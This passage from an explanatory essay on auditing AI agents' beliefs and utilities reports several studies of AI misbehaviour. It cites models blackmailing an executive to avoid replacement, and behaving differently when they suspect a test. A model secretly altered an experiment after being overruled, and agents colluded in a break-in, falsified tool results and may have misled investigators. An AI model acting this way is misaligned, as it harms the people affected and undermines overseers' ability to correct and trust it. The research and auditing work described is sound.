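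Neither kind of intervention isolates a belief about the grid, because the added sentence names a move and the probe at the edited site measures decisiveness. To test a belief, the researchers would have to make the model believe the door was locked, for example, and see whether it went for the key.

### Beliefs in strategic games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did target beliefs in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on games with hidden information. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the model must work out how often its opponent chooses each. The prompt lists the payoffs, so the researchers didn't have to infer the model's values from its choices. The other games were a three-player version of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to hide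 that.

Researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations just before it chose an action, and called the probes' output the model's internal belief. They also asked the model directly what it believed.

| Game | What the model had to infer | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | The opponent's probabilities | Internal |
| A or B | The equilibrium (strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone) | Internal |
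| Poker | An opponent's card | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Stated |

The exception probably arose because the researchers used a cruder method for the secret word. They couldn't train an ordinary probe for it, so they compared the activations with the model's own representation of each word.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since they learned from games with known answers and the model answered without such training. But Llama must have done some of the calculation itself, because a linear predictor trained on the moves and payoffs alone did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium, while the probe could read it from the activations.

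### Where the two links broke

Sobotka and colleagues separate two links, from observations to beliefs and from beliefs to actions. The link from observations to beliefs weakened as the inference became more complicated. When the opponent was one of two types with different fixed probabilities, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, their accuracy fell below 65%.

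Beliefs also responded less accurately to new evidence as a game went on. By Bayes' rule, each observation should change the log odds by a fixed amount. In the A-or-B game, the correlation between the correct changes and those in the internal beliefs fell by more than half within ten rounds. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later became too small. If the payments agent changed its log odds by only half the correct amount after each report of a duplicate, each report would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9. After three reports, its credence would be 0.92 instead of 0.997, and it would check a charge it should refund.

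The second link failed even when the belief was accurate. In about 95% of the A-or-B games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best response to their internal beliefs. A model falls short whenever it gives the worse action any probability, so that figure includes tiny gains, and the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded belief would have gained it 96.2% of the rest.

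Part of the cause was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it was much less likely to choose B when B was best. The bias toward A remained when the researchers reversed the order of the options. An auditor could check for a similar bias in the payments agent by renaming its tools.

To test whether the beliefs affected the actions, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations, pushing the model towards a different belief about its opponent. In the A-or-B game, this moved the model's action probabilities closer to those it would have had if that belief were true in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss-20b stayed near chance. The probed belief therefore influences the action only weakly. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more,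 but didn't consistently increase their payoffs.

A model can also act well without the belief that a probe is meant to detect. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, where the types differed only in their payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have chosen its moves directly from the past moves and payoffs. Likewise, if the payments agent had no belief about duplicates, that would not prove that it refunds at random.

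### Stronger models and outside auditors

The evidence about the second link comes mainly from open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, tested in small worlds with a few clearly defined actions. In the games, the models were also prompted to answer without explaining themselves, whereas deployed agents usually reason first.

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the parts of their study that don't need activations on three commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model released in March 2026, nearly closed the gap in the two-action games. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of the three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the preference for one letter. Their updating still got worse over time, but more slowly. These results suggest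 that stronger models and explicit reasoning reduce the problem, but they can't show whether the commercial models hold more accurate beliefs than they state.

Most outside auditors also lack access to a model's activations, because companies that sell access to the model rarely provide them. These auditors can use the black-box tests on reports and choices, or build a reference agent. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make decisions over long periods, compares each agent with a Bayesian program that receives the same observations. A reference that knew the hidden state would outperform the agent partly because it had more information, so the comparison could mistake the agent's lack of information for poor decision-making.

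For the payments agent, such a program would reach a credence of 0.97 after two independent reports of a duplicate, and then check. If the agent refunds instead, the auditor knows that the agent misused the evidence but not which link failed. *STOCKTAKE* uses the agent's written rationales to find out, since they show when the agent notices a problem and whether it then acts on it. This works only if the rationales reflect how the agent decides, but a model that decides halfway through its reasoning may write much of its rationale afterwards.

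## Auditing an agent by changing what it believes

A rationale that an agent writes after deciding can't show what caused the decision, and logs have a similar weakness. Suppose the payments agent reported a credence above 0.98 for 200 complaints and refunded 190 of them, then reported a lower credence for another 200 and refunded 10. The logs would look like this if the agent acted on its beliefs, but also if receipts both raised its reported credence and triggered refunds directly.

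The auditor can compare complaints that are alike in other respects, but can match them only on features that the log records and the auditor thinks of. The auditor needs to know what the agent would have done with the same complaint if it had believed something else. The log doesn't show this because each complaint occurred only once.

### Acting as if

One definition of belief is built on this kind of what-if question. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take it from earlier work by Ward and co-authors. An agent believes φ if

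1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

In their example, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. A weak player therefore does best to defend, as a strong one does, and the opponent doesn't attack. The opponent also wouldn't have attacked if it had seen that the player was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the player was weak. It therefore believes that the player is strong, and this belief is false whenever the player is weak.

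*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this "acceptance" because the definition makes no claim about the agent's mental states. It also distinguishes belief from ignorance. If the payments agent refunds when it observes a duplicate charge and refuses when it observes a single charge, then an immediate refund means it believes there was a duplicate, and checking first means it believes neither. But if it refuses every complaint, nobody can tell what it believes from its behaviour.

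The definition doesn't measure how strong a belief is. Since both types of player defend, the opponent learns nothing from the defence and its credence stays at 0.9, yet it counts as having the same belief as an opponent who is certain. Belief in this sense also depends on the stakes. At a credence of 0.99, the payments agent refunds and so counts as believing in a duplicate. If the company raised the loss from a wrong refund to 1,000, a refund would lose 10 on average, and the agent would check instead. It would then no longer count as believing in a duplicate, even though its evidence and credence hadn't changed. An auditor therefore needs to measure credence separately.

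### Pairs of runs

A belief intervention changes what the agent believes and leaves the rest of its task unchanged. The auditor runs the agent on two versions of a case that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a bank notice reports a duplicate. In a copy of each transcript, the auditor asks the agent for the probability of a duplicate to check that the belief changed. The auditor then compares the agent's actions in the two runs.

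| | The action changes | The action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The reported belief changes** | The belief may have caused the change | The action ignores the belief, or both credences call for the same action |
| **The reported belief stays the same** | Something else in the edit affects the action, or the report misses a change in belief | The intervention probably failed |

The second possibility in the top right is easy to overlook. Raising the payments agent's credence from 0.30 to 0.79 should not change its action, because checking is the best action at both levels. The action should change only if the credences in the two versions fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

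The new text might change both the agent's belief and its action without the belief causing the action. For example, the words "duplicate confirmed" might trigger the refund tool whatever the agent believes. To guard against this, the auditor can produce the same credence in several ways, such as with a bank notice, a processor's flag and a message from a colleague. If the agent acts the same way each time, its belief is a better explanation than a reaction to particular words.

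### Ways to change a belief

| Intervention | Example | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a tool result | A bank notice reports no duplicate | It may contradict the rest of the transcript |
| Alter the context | The prompt or a memory file states that the charge is a duplicate | The model may treat the statement as an instruction |
| Train the model on synthetic documents | Thousands of articles describe how a processor flags duplicates | The model's other knowledge and habits |
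| Steer the activations | Add the direction that a probe associates with duplicates | Other information in the same activations |

Altering a tool result is usually the best way to change a belief about a single charge, because the agent normally learns about charges from tool results. Steering leaves the text unchanged, but it had only a weak effect in the strategic games in the previous section. It also needs a control, such as steering by the same amount in a random direction.

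*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) examines how deeply a model holds beliefs that have been implanted in it. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, 24 false facts, one at a time. These ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers compared three ways of implanting them: persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights that store a fact, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

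To see whether the model applied a fact without a reminder, the researchers gave it related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting the model and training it on synthetic documents worked well, except for the most implausible facts, while editing it directly worked poorly. The researchers then either told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, but the model trained on documents usually kept it. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted beliefs either.

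The prompted model therefore meets the acting-as-if definition of belief in ordinary tasks, but its belief is shallow. An auditor who writes "this charge is a duplicate" into the prompt may learn only what the agent does when it is told that a charge is a duplicate.

Beliefs from synthetic documents had gaps too. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A check on the agent's belief should therefore resemble the situation in which the agent acts. Ordinary probes for truth classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and it failed to do so only for the most plausible facts from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't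 prove the model disbelieved the other implanted facts, because the probe may have detected the unusual style of the documents.

Synthetic documents suit general facts, such as how reliable a processor's flags are, better than facts about one customer's charge. Training on them also alters the agent under audit. Without the ordinary web pages and a tag at the start of each document, the model brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. An auditor could allow for such effects by training a second copy of the agent on the same number of documents about a topic unrelated to refunds.

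### An audit of the payments agent

Suppose an auditor takes 100 past complaints and removes everything after the customer's first message. In the prompt, the auditor states that 30% of such complaints concern duplicates and gives the accuracy of each independent source that sends a notice. The auditor then varies the notices. For example, a report of a duplicate from a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of a duplicate by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The agent handles each complaint once at each of nine levels of evidence, for a total of 900 runs. The results below are made up.

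| Notices | Credence by Bayes' rule | Best action | Refuse | Check | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicate (90% source) | 0.045 | Refuse | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| No duplicate (80% source) | 0.097 | Refuse | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| No duplicate (75% source) | 0.125 | Check | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| None | 0.30 | Check | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Duplicate (90% source) | 0.79 | Check | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Duplicate (two 90% sources) | 0.972 | Check | 0% | 38% | 62% |
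| The same two, and a 55% source | 0.977 | Check | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| The same two, and a 60% source | 0.981 | Refund | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| Duplicate (three 90% sources) | 0.997 | Refund | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The refund rate should jump at a credence of 0.98, but it rises only from 64% to 66% there and passes 50% somewhere between 0.79 and 0.972. Fitting an S-shaped curve through those two points puts the agent's threshold at about 0.96. This estimate is rough, so the auditor should also test credences in between, such as the 0.94 produced by one 90% source and one 80% source. The lower threshold is nearly correct, with the agent switching from refusing to checking at about 0.12 instead of 0.10.

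The low threshold for refunds could mean that the agent overestimates the evidence or that it gives too little weight to wrong refunds. The credences it reports in the copied transcripts help distinguish these explanations. If it reports 0.99 after two notices, it is overestimating the evidence. If it reports 0.97, a threshold of 0.96 suggests that it treats a wrong refund as a loss of 50 instead of 100.

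The agent loses more from its occasional refunds at 0.79 than from the threshold problem. At 0.79, a refund loses 18.6 more than a check on average, so refunding 10% of the time wastes 1.86 per complaint. At 0.972, a refund loses only 0.80 more, so refunding 62% of the time wastes about 0.50 per complaint.

The auditor should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the customer's name, the tone and length of the message, the layout of the notices and the names of the tools. A receipt doesn't belong on this list, because it is evidence. It is also useful to add two contradictory notices from equally reliable sources. Their effects cancel out, so the credence returns to 0.30 whichever arrives first, and the agent should check about as often as it does with no notices. If it refunds more often when the report of a duplicate comes last, its actions depend on the order of the evidence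 as well as its content.

### How many runs

An agent can act differently on identical inputs, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If the payments agent refunds 62% of the time in a given case and checks the rest of the time, two identical runs will end in different actions 47% of the time.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how much an agent's actions vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Four models released in 2024 and 2025 each answered 200 questions ten times, and could search for and open documents. On average, the ten runs contained 2.3 different sequences of actions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Auditors can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, but this doesn't always remove it. In a smaller test with five runs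 per question at a temperature of zero, Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of actions in every run, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. Either way, an audit should use the same settings as the deployed agent.

Models were also less accurate on questions where their runs varied more. They were right 82% to 87% of the time when they used at most two sequences for a question, compared with 41% to 65% when they used four or more. Some of this difference arises because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. For Claude, no relationship remained once Mehta controlled for difficulty. On 100 questions, agreement between runs predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to useless.

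But an agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent used at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong. Repeating one complaint therefore can't replace testing others.

The number of runs the auditor needs depends on the size of the effect. Ten runs of each version are usually enough to detect a change in the refund rate from 10% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs nearly 400 of each.

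Rare violations need a different calculation. If the agent breaks a rule in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor finds no violations in 300 runs, the violation rate is probably below about 1%. At that rate, a company that handles a million complaints a year could still have 10,000 violations. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs with no violations.

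The runs must also be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the agent always mishandles a particular 5% of complaints and handles the rest correctly. An auditor who runs 30 complaints ten times each has a 21% chance of missing the problem. If the auditor instead runs 300 different complaints once each, the chance is practically zero. Runs can also affect one another through a shared database or memory file. Mehta avoided this by using tools that kept no record of earlier runs.

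### When the agent thinks it is being tested

An agent's belief that it is being tested is harder to study, because the audit can create it. Contradictory notices or an oddly neat series of complaints may make the payments agent suspicious, and that can change which action is best. Suppose it thinks a wrong refund does no harm in a test, while a check has a loss of 2 either way. At a credence of 0.972 in a duplicate, a refund normally has an expected loss of 2.80. If the agent also has a credence of 0.3 that it is in a test, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 2.80 = 1.96, and a refund becomes slightly better than a check. In the audit above, this could make the agent's threshold look too low even if it would apply the right one to real customers.

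Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which 16 models acted as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers made blackmail look like the only way for the agent to protect its goal. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time.

The researchers also told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in an evaluation. This split is based on what Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning, according to a passage from Anthropic that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

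That is a large difference, but the researchers sorted the runs by a belief that the model formed itself, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both the belief and the action. Both rates are also well below 96%, so if the scenarios were otherwise alike, asking the question made blackmail less common.

The same experiments include a better example of a belief intervention, in which the researchers, rather than the model, decided which belief each run would involve. They varied whether the model expected to be replaced by writing emails that either announced its replacement or clearly ruled it out. They separately varied whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, but either one alone led some models to behave harmfully.

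Newer measurements of models' suspicion of being tested are less clear. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each in a simulated AI laboratory, where the model's colleagues had overruled its objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In 12 runs it mentioned that the situation might be a test, compared with 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at most 2 for any model from another company.

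| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Runs | Secretly altered the experiment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a possible test | 12 | 7 (58%) | 32% to 81% |
| Didn't mention one | 8 | 4 (50%) | 22% to 78% |

The intervals overlap so much that suspicion could have increased sabotage, reduced it or had no effect. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Ten of the other models never secretly altered the experiment, but each had only 20 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The results also don't provide a fair ranking, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures and tailored this one to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

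An auditor could vary an agent's suspicion that it is being tested by preparing two versions of the same complaints, one with realistic details and one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User". The auditor would compare the agent's actions in the two versions, then use copies of the transcripts to ask the agent how likely it thought it was being tested. Asking before the agent acts, as Anthropic did, could plant the suspicion. If the agent's suspicion clearly differs between the versions but its refund rates are the same, the audit's results are more likely to apply to real customers.

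### Agents in use

Once an agent is in use, the auditor can replay real cases. In a replay, the model receives a recorded transcript up to just before a decision and continues from there, with tools that have no real effects. The auditor can change one tool result in a copy of the transcript and run both versions many times. Because the customers and messages are real, the agent has less evidence that it is being tested. The auditor should choose transcripts at random, because those flagged by a runtime monitor show only the failures the monitor can detect.

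Replays require the same model, settings and prompts as the original run. If the agent opens a record it didn't open the first time, the auditor also has to supply plausible contents for it.

Investigators can learn a lot without such experiments, as they did after an attack in July 2026. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

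To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into a target. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without breaking in. They could have submitted these and passed, but the investigation makes a strong case that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents' reasoning, their messages to one another and days of unnecessary work all point to this false belief.

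The agents acted as though they had seen such a scorer, so they meet the first half of the acting-as-if definition. The second half requires that they would have acted differently if they had learned there was none. This is very plausible, but the records aren't enough to confirm it.

METR is less certain about why agents joined. AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and listed every apparent reason.

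| Apparent reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so the counts don't show which ones mattered. When an AI model picked a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR finds these two motives hard to tell apart and didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. An agent that wrote that it was helping its peers might have joined without that reason, and the records contain no second run of the same agent with the reason removed.

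The evidence has other weaknesses. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people, but says it could have missed stronger ones.

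The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages and sometimes taking orders from one another. Because they are not independent runs, we can't infer from this figure how often an agent would join on its own.

An investigator could answer some of these questions by replaying transcripts. They could take a transcript from just before an agent joined, add a reliable statement that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether the agent submits its flag instead. But about 95% of the agents that took part were instances of an internal OpenAI model, which METR could not query. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

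## Behaviour driven by utilities

The same belief can lead an agent to act differently when the stakes change, even if a replay shows that the belief affects what the agent does. A rule that maps beliefs to actions doesn't include the stakes because its author has already taken them into account.

### A rule for one set of costs

The argument for this has four steps:

1. An agent's best action is the one with the highest expected utility, which depends on its credences and its utilities.
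2. As long as the utilities stay the same, the best action varies only with the credences. We can then write the policy as a rule that mentions nothing else.
3. The thresholds in that rule come from the utilities. For the payments agent, they are ratios between the losses.
4. If those ratios change, the best action changes at some credences, but the rule doesn't.

The rule is therefore a compressed utility function, valid for one set of circumstances. An unsure payments agent's rule would also depend on the costs if someone rejected the first step and preferred to minimise the worst possible loss. The agent would then check when a check cost 20 or less and refuse when it cost more.

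If a check costs c, the thresholds derived earlier become c/20 for refusing and 1 − c/100 for refunding.

| Cost of a check | Refuse below | Check between | Refund above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 16.7 or more | 0.83 | Never | 0.83 |

The range in which the agent should check the ledger shrinks to zero when c/20 = 1 − c/100, which gives c ≈ 16.7. Above that cost, the agent should refuse or refund without checking.

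Suppose the cost of a check rises from 2 to 10 and nobody updates the rule. At a credence of 0.30, the agent still checks and loses 10, although a refusal would lose only 6 on average. At 0.97, it also checks and loses 10, although a refund would lose only 3 on average. At 0.79, checking is still the best choice. The agent's beliefs have not changed, and an audit that compared its switching points with the old values of 0.10 and 0.98 would find nothing wrong.

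The rule that tests for knowledge is even less flexible, because it requires a check whenever the agent doesn't know the answer. If a check reduced utility by 50, the agent would still check rather than refuse, even though refusing could reduce utility by at most 20.

### The miners problem

A standard example in decision theory shows why a rule has to refer to the agent's beliefs, not just to the facts. In the version from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. There are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. The table shows how many miners die.

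| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft leads to five expected deaths and blocking neither leads to one, so it is best to block neither. Yet blocking neither is not the best action in either state. If we write a rule for the best action in each state, we get "if the miners are in A, block A" and "if the miners are in B, block B". These rules cover every possibility, but an agent following them would never leave both shafts open. Choosing the best action for the most likely state doesn't help either. At a credence of 0.6 that the miners are in A, the agent would block A, with four expected deaths instead of one.

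The payments agent's check has the same structure, since a refund is better if the charge is a duplicate and a refusal is better if it isn't. The difficulty can also arise when an agent can't gather information. Blocking neither shaft can be the best choice even though, unlike a check, it reveals nothing about where the miners are.

A knowledge test can produce this choice by blocking a shaft if the agent knows the miners are in it and otherwise blocking neither. The test gives the right choice at a credence of 0.5. At 0.95, it still blocks neither shaft and one miner dies, while blocking the likelier shaft would lead to only 0.5 deaths on average. A rule that blocks a shaft at any credence above 0.9 gives the right choice in both cases.

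That threshold depends on the number of deaths. If leaving both shafts open killed four miners, the threshold would be 0.6. If it killed six, we should always block the likelier shaft. An agent following the knowledge test would leave both open even if that killed nine. The threshold also depends on what the agent values. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one miner for the others would block one shaft, even with the same beliefs about where the miners are.

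### Different utilities, same thresholds

An auditor can find where an agent switches from one action to another, but wants to predict what the agent will do when the stakes change.

Two utility functions represent the same preferences under expected utility if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant (*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 2026). Tripling all the payments agent's losses therefore doesn't change which actions it prefers.

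Other differences matter as soon as the auditor leaves the range they tested. Suppose they find thresholds of 0.10 and 0.98 for charges of $50. At least three agents would fit:

- For a proportional agent, the loss from a mistake grows with the size of the charge.
- For a flat agent, a mistake costs the same whatever the size of the charge.
- A rule-follower uses 0.10 and 0.98 regardless of any costs.

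| Test | Proportional agent | Flat agent | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 charge, check costs 2 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| $500 charge, check costs 2 | 0.01 and 0.998 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| $50 charge, check costs 10 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| $500 charge, check costs 20 | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.83 only | 0.10 and 0.98 |

Changing the size of the charge distinguishes the proportional agent from the other two, and changing the cost of a check distinguishes the rule-follower. The auditor should make these changes separately, because if both numbers rise tenfold, as in the last row, the proportional agent looks just like the rule-follower.

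It also helps to change only the stated loss from a wrong refund, as in the audit of reported credences. If an insurer covers half of that loss, the upper threshold should fall from 0.98 to 0.96 and the lower one should stay at 0.10.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) dealt with a similar ambiguity in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, where LLMs played games with a scripted partner. In one game, both players draw on a shared resource. A player who takes less protects the resource but may also earn more, because heavy use reduces the return on each unit of effort, so restraint is consistent with both environmental concern and pure self-interest. To separate such motives, they varied the environmental stakes and the players' relative earnings across 500 scenarios for each game.

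### Do LLMs have stable utilities?

These tests are most useful if the agent has stable utilities to discover. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do. They gave 23 LLMs pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. The full set contained 500 outcomes, and the researchers presented the pairs in both orders. They then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

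Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The formula predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Thresholds depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a consistent ranking doesn't show. Mazeika and colleagues' results on lotteries are more relevant here. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

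Critics object that the method of questioning creates some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) points out that the questions gave the model no way to say that the lives were equally valuable. In the paper's own experiments, a four-point scale without a neutral midpoint also produced a ranking of countries.

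Other details of the questions also affect models' answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that all the instruction-tuned models it tested were sensitive to the order of the options. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' value profiles by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six preferences. Mazeika and colleagues present the options in both orders, which reduces the order effect but can also conceal it, because a model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent between the two outcomes.

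In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found inconsistencies even after controlling for order, wording and labels. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model with a single noisy ranking usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models violated this condition. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman over the athlete.

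This is a stricter test than counting cycles. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can explain some of the violations, though not an actual cycle like the one above. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. The number depended on the task as well as the model. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes required about three. The violations also occurred in comparisons of city populations, so they don't always reflect conflicting values.

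Another approach is to make an outcome better and see whether the model chooses it more often. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) created seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
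|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a fall from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure. Even so, the full model did worse than Mini, which is evidence against coherence simply increasing with scale, and reasoning made a bigger difference than size.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

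Even consistent preferences between written outcomes may not affect how a model does its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was selected as the best. When the model ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its work 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Directly instructing the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%.

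One explanation is that the models didn't believe the promise. An agent has no reason to work harder for a good outcome if it doesn't expect its work to bring it about. But the models did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor, so they didn't ignore the promises altogether.

Abels and colleagues found a similar gap with three open models of about 30 billion parameters. The models weighted their own and their partner's earnings roughly equally when dividing money in simple one-off choices, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Preferences and decision habits fitted to one game still helped predict choices in the others. An auditor should therefore estimate the payments agent's utilities from its decisions about refunds, not from a questionnaire about how much it values fairness.

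*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the payments case. It uses the same models and diagnostic tasks as the earlier tests of whether actions match reported beliefs, but estimates the losses from a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explain the decisions, given the reported probabilities. As with the payments agent, the choices reveal only the ratios between these losses, and only if the reported probabilities are close to the ones the model uses.

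| Model | Decisions that match the fitted costs | Decisions that match the costs the model reports for the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The comparison is biased towards the fitted costs, because they were estimated from the same decisions they were tested on. Some models also deferred almost every time on certain tasks, so fitted costs could match those decisions without revealing much about the models' utilities. Still, an auditor can't rely on the agent's own account of what it considers costly.

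When the prompt included the true probability of disease, 90% to 99% of decisions matched the costs fitted to those decisions. But these costs differed from the earlier ones, and the models acted as if deferral now had a higher cost. This complicates the belief interventions in the previous section. If an auditor writes a credence into the payments agent's prompt and the agent stops checking, the new number may have changed how the agent weighs the costs as well as what it believes. The auditor can test for this by fitting the thresholds separately with and without the number in the prompt.

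### Must capable agents maximise utility?

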